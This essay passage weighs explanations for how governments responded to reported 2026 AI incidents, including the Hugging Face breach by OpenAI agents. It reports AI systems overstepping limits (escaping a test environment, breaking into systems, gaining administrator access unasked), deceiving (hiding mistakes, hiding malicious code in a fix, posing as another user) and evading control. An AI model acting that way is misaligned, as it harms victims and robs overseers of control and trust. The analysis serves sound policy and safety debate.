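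The essay's author thinks later events removed both excuses, yet officials hardly reacted to these events. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker to run entirely on AI. The hacking of nine Mexican agencies exposed hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. In a related break-in at a water utility, Claude identified the systems that control physical equipment and planned a route to them, though the attackers had not asked it to.

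The best defence of H, the claim about visible harm and political will, is that none of these three incidents was a fair test. Mythos's escape did no known damage, few people heard about JadePuffer, and some Mexican agencies denied the break-in, so none met all the conditions if H requires people to see the harm and blame AI for it.

That defence is reasonable, but it commits believers in H to expecting a stronger response to an incident that does meet the conditions. Several have said that the Hugging Face breach came close to meeting them. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* calls it as clear a warning shot "as we could reasonably have hoped for at this stage". Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the breach for the testing organisation METR, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it might be the clearest warning of lost control that people ever get. The agents were capable enough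 to carry out an elaborate scheme but barely tried to hide it from humans, and she expects later ones to be more careful. Anybody who agrees with her can't explain a weak response by saying that the warning was unclear. They can still say that governments need more time, which is fair after less than five months.

### Why the response might not count

Those who expected governments to do little can dismiss the response as voluntary or symbolic. The September accord supports this view because it has no penalties, and because similar promises that companies made to President Biden in 2023 did not prevent the incidents of 2026. Nate Soares, who had predicted in 2022 that warning shots would change little, was unimpressed even when more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to help slow development. The blogger Scott Alexander paraphrased Soares's reaction as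 "too little, too late" and urged him to "take the W" in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

The June export-control directive is harder to call symbolic, because it took two models away from everyone who used them. A sceptic could say that it lasted only eighteen days, or that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. There is some evidence for both points. But a sceptic who dismisses pledges because they aren't binding, and then dismisses a binding order because it was short, should say how long an order would have to last to count as more than symbolic.

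Another complaint is that officials reacted to the wrong danger, and the law professor Kate Klonick makes the best case for it. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large developers report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, objects that a kill switch is a remedy for machines that are too powerful, whereas she thinks the breach revealed a company that had disabled its own safeguards and set up its containment badly. She would prefer independent audits, mandatory incident reports, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for tests inside companies, which most existing and proposed rules do not cover.

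Her criticism doesn't fit the White House accord, which covers audits and internal controls. That is fairly close to what she wanted, except that the accord is voluntary. The Kill Switch Act would have been binding, but according to Parekh, Lieu could not interest enough colleagues. Critics who make both complaints can reject almost any response, because some measures will be voluntary and others will address something else.

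Klonick herself did expect regulation. "The only question is when," she wrote. Without a date, that forecast can't fail.

### Why the incident might not count

People who doubt that AI is very dangerous had to explain the breach itself. Many security specialists blamed poor engineering. Dan Guido of the firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab. They had good grounds, since OpenAI admitted lowering the models' guardrails for the test. The carelessness surprised even the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he had expected that an AI might hack its way out of a test, but not that nobody would check on it for a week. He worried that such carelessness let everyone dismiss the people involved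 as "just incompetent".

Anthropic, Meta and Google all found incidents when they checked their own records, which they should not have if the problem was one careless company. Doubters can reply that the whole industry is careless. That may be true, but it is a reason for outside rules. Klonick draws that conclusion without believing that the models are about to go rogue.

Other doubters called the story hype. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Platformer's editor, Casey Newton, replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, which attacked a partner for days before the company noticed. Klonick's version of the complaint is stronger. She doesn't think OpenAI staged anything, but she points out that its apology also advertised its models' capabilities, shortly before the company planned to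 sell shares to the public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had paused training after the breach. Alexander took this as evidence against the marketing theory, because a company was unlikely to invent an incident that delayed its own products. He said he would "eat crow" if OpenAI had needed to stop for some other reason, and few others in the dispute stated so plainly what would prove them wrong.

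A third group said the models had only done what one would expect. One of Newton's critics attributed the attack to training on "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton answered that a company whose data is being stolen won't care where the thief got the idea. Many people who fear AI also said they had expected the breach. Alexander thought Altman should have found it "the most bog-standard possible expectation". The breach's predictability therefore doesn't settle how dangerous it was.

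According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen took the limited damage as a sign that such attacks are not so bad. Alexander compared this to feeling the first light rain of a hurricane and deciding that the storm will be mild. The comparison is fair if models keep getting better at hacking, as they have for years. But the incident does give Cowen's view some support, because a mild first incident is more likely if most incidents are mild, though a single case is weak evidence.

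### Putting three questions to each explanation

An explanation deserves more trust if someone gave it before the event, if it predicts something new, and if that prediction has held up when checked. Most of these explanations were given after the event.

| Explanation | Belief it protects | Given before the event? | What it predicts | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm was too small | H | Only with far higher thresholds, such as lc's millions of deaths | Greater harm brings a greater response | Against: the Mexican hack apparently did more damage than the espionage campaign and drew less response |
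| The AI was not autonomous enough | H | No | More autonomous attacks bring a greater response | Mixed: officials pursued the Hugging Face breach but not JadePuffer |
| The response was only voluntary | Governments won't restrain AI | Not in those terms | No binding federal law on leading developers | Correct so far, but a new Congress sits in January |
| The response addressed the wrong danger | Governments won't respond sensibly | Partly: Yudkowsky and Soares warned of it in 2025 | New rules ignore tests inside companies | Mixed: the accord covers internal controls but is not binding |
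| OpenAI was careless | AI itself is not very dangerous | No | Other companies find no such incidents | Against |
| The story was hype | AI is less capable than companies say | As a general suspicion, yes | Companies avoid costly restraint | Against: OpenAI paused training |
| The behaviour was expected | Either view of the danger | Seldom in writing | More incidents of the same kind | Correct, but both sides can claim it |

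Two further explanations make definite enough predictions to be worth working through.

### Whether an incident needs an authoritative messenger

Digital Spirits says the July incidents drew attention partly because they made a good story and partly because "actors with authority (the labs) took the time to stress that they mattered". Only a few specialist outlets reported on JadePuffer, and little-known security firms supplied most of the details about Mexico. Anthropic had mentioned Mythos's escape deep in a 244-page document.

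Mythos is the best evidence for the idea. Anthropic publicised the model's skill at hacking, and within days the Treasury Secretary was discussing it with the heads of banks. The escape, which Anthropic did not publicise, got almost no attention. Both cases involved the same company, model and month. But officials may have cared more about banks than about a model posting on web pages.

An authoritative messenger was evidently not enough to cause alarm about the espionage campaign. Anthropic gave the campaign a dedicated report and newspapers put it on their front pages, but Congress held what the essay calls a "sleepy" hearing. The essay's author could answer that the attack was less autonomous than OpenAI's, but that would use the earlier excuse to defend the new one. The alarm in July also had sources other than authority. When fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, they relied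 partly on news reports that it had missed earlier warning signs.

The essay came out after the July disclosures, so its fit with them doesn't count in its favor. But it implies that officials will respond to an incident disclosed later if a leading company stresses it, and will mostly ignore it if nobody with authority does.

Meta disclosed a similar incident while the author was finishing the essay, and Google confirmed three in September. No government seems to have taken action over either company's disclosure alone. In September OpenAI also disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour, in which models hid mistakes or looked for passwords, and promised regular reports. AI Governance Institute's *AI Governance Weekly* (2026) reports that in the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that executives could face criminal liability for what their AI agents do. His remarks followed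 break-ins by four companies' agents, so they are weak evidence about the effect of any one announcement. Australia's prime minister, who has more authority than any company, announced an intrusion into a government website but no binding measure.

The investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research is harder to score. Its report revealed much more alarming behaviour than OpenAI's first announcement, but some close followers of the story complained that newspapers covered it only briefly. An essay about it by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spread widely. Platformer notes that both the essay and OpenAI's own report mention agents gaining full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The investigation did not cover that episode, and OpenAI said little about it. Officials don't appear to have singled the episode out, as the authority idea would predict.

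A rival explanation is novelty. OpenAI's disclosure was the first of its kind, and officials may have reacted less to each later one, whoever announced it. That fits Meta and Google better. Seriousness could also be the reason, because OpenAI's model found and used a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's incidents looked less serious by the essay's own account. The strong version of the authority idea, that a prominent announcement is enough, has failed. A weaker version, that such announcements help people notice an incident, is still plausible. A useful test would be a new and serious kind of incident that only a small security firm reports. Officials would overlook it if the authority idea is right, but not if the novelty explanation is.

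### Whether five conditions explain the missing treaty

The five conditions drawn from nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19 were a trusted institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, favourable politics and a ready solution. AI met few of them in 2025, which implied that governments would react narrowly before agreeing to any treaty.

So far that is what has happened. Governments have sent subpoenas and requests for information, and no treaty limits the development of advanced AI. In September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. Unlike most of the explanations in the table, this one came before the incidents of 2026.

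The prediction was easy to get right, though. Even after Chernobyl, the fastest of the four cases, governments took five months to reach agreement, and by early December only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Suppose someone using the five conditions gave a treaty a 1% chance by then, and someone who thought a clear cause and cross-border harm were enough gave it 10%. The absence of a treaty was 99% likely on the first view and 90% likely on the second, so it should multiply the odds in favour of the five conditions by only 1.1.

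The word "treaty" also has to be defined carefully. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. The convention doesn't limit how powerful a system anyone may build. A supporter of the five conditions can reasonably say that the account concerns agreements made in response to a danger, and that this convention wasn't such an agreement. But a supporter who said so only when somebody brought up the convention would be reinterpreting the account to protect it.

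The 2026 incidents changed some of the conditions. The cause is clearer, because investigators traced the Hugging Face breach to particular AI agents, and the harm has crossed a border, because another of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government system. But AI still has no international body with the standing of the nuclear agency. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, whom Alexander quotes, thought an agreement would require experts to draft a treaty that both the United States and China had reason to sign, the two governments to talk, and engineers to find ways for each side to check on the other. When he wrote, officials expected talks between the two countries to begin in September.

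His list suggests a better test. Suppose Washington and Beijing both want limits before either can check whether the other is cheating. If all five conditions matter, they should fail to agree until engineers solve that problem, but if politics matters most, they should sign anyway. Someone independent would have to judge beforehand whether the methods of checking were ready, because after a signing everyone will be tempted to say they must have been.

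### Whether the case for a ban can be tested

The AI company Mechanize had already made a broader accusation in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers no theory that data could refute. Most of the dispute is about how AI systems behave, but it also affects strategy because the book argues for an international ban on superintelligence.

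The accusation has some force there. If governments adopt a ban and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say that the ban worked. If there is no ban and no catastrophe, they will say that nobody has built a dangerous enough system yet. Neither outcome would show that a ban was unnecessary.

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* replies that the book's later chapters argue for international coordination to stop anyone from building superintelligence before researchers know how to make it safe. That makes the ban conditional, so supporters could say now what evidence of safety would persuade them to lift it. Other people who fear AI answer that a theory can be tested only where it disagrees with a rival. They correctly predicted that AI systems would pursue goals and resist control, while others expected passive tools. But their theory predicts much the same events, until near the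 end, as the view that companies will fix each problem as it appears, so Mechanize's optimism is equally hard to test in the meantime. Building a superintelligence would settle the question, but supporters of a ban want to prevent that.

A ban is easier to test as a political strategy. For example, inspectors could practise looking for a hidden training run. If they kept missing it, that would count against the ban even if superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares think.

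Patel raised a similar worry in an August interview with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Anthropic's audits had found less misbehaviour as its models improved, but Greenblatt was still worried. "But how do we falsify this?" Patel asked. Greenblatt said that he would be more concerned if the results were getting worse. Since early 2025 he had expected misbehaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more extreme. He thought this had roughly happened, except for a recent increase in misbehaviour that he had not expected. That increase contradicted part of his theory, so the theory was evidently falsifiable at least in part. However, he was describing his old forecast from memory, and Tetlock's experts often misremembered theirs in their own favour.

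### People who said they had been wrong

In the same interview, Patel described changing his mind about how models learn to cheat. He had thought that training strengthens only the particular tricks that earn a model a high score, so a model that cheats on tests would not invent different ways of cheating. Then Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Greenblatt, the model offered an open-source project a useful fix with malicious code hidden in it. When the maintainer refused, the model created a second account and posed as another user to vouch for the first. Patel found this frightening because training seemed unlikely to have ever rewarded that exact trick.

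Patel kept part of his position. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* reads him as still believing that AI mostly learns to do things from examples of them. He changed his mind further after METR published its report. Greenblatt had already been investigating the breach when they talked, and he had based parts of a supposedly fictional scenario on events he could not yet disclose. Patel had thought the scenario far-fetched, and he later admitted his mistake. Because he happened to judge the evidence without knowing it was real, he couldn't adjust his standards to suit the result.

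The investigators were surprised as well. One of them, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had been "very wrong about" when she started, beginning with the scale of the attack. According to a summary in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews complained in 2015 that charitable donors were paying too much attention to AI risk, and he now says he was wrong. He still doesn't expect AI to make the economy grow by 30% a year. Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) lists the Hugging Face breach among the reasons for a change of mind.

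All these people changed their minds about what AI systems do. Very few said they had been wrong about how governments respond, perhaps because an agent's logs can show plainly what it did, while a weak government response always has several possible explanations.

Alexander wrote that he increasingly accepted that most people won't believe in an obvious problem until it happens. He found some hope in this, because they may pay attention once it does. He doesn't expect this to help with a real superintelligence, which would avoid giving a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked in 2020 what a warning shot might look like, became more hopeful when the AI companies' employees published their letter. Alexander reckoned that Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival rose by less than ten percentage points as a result.
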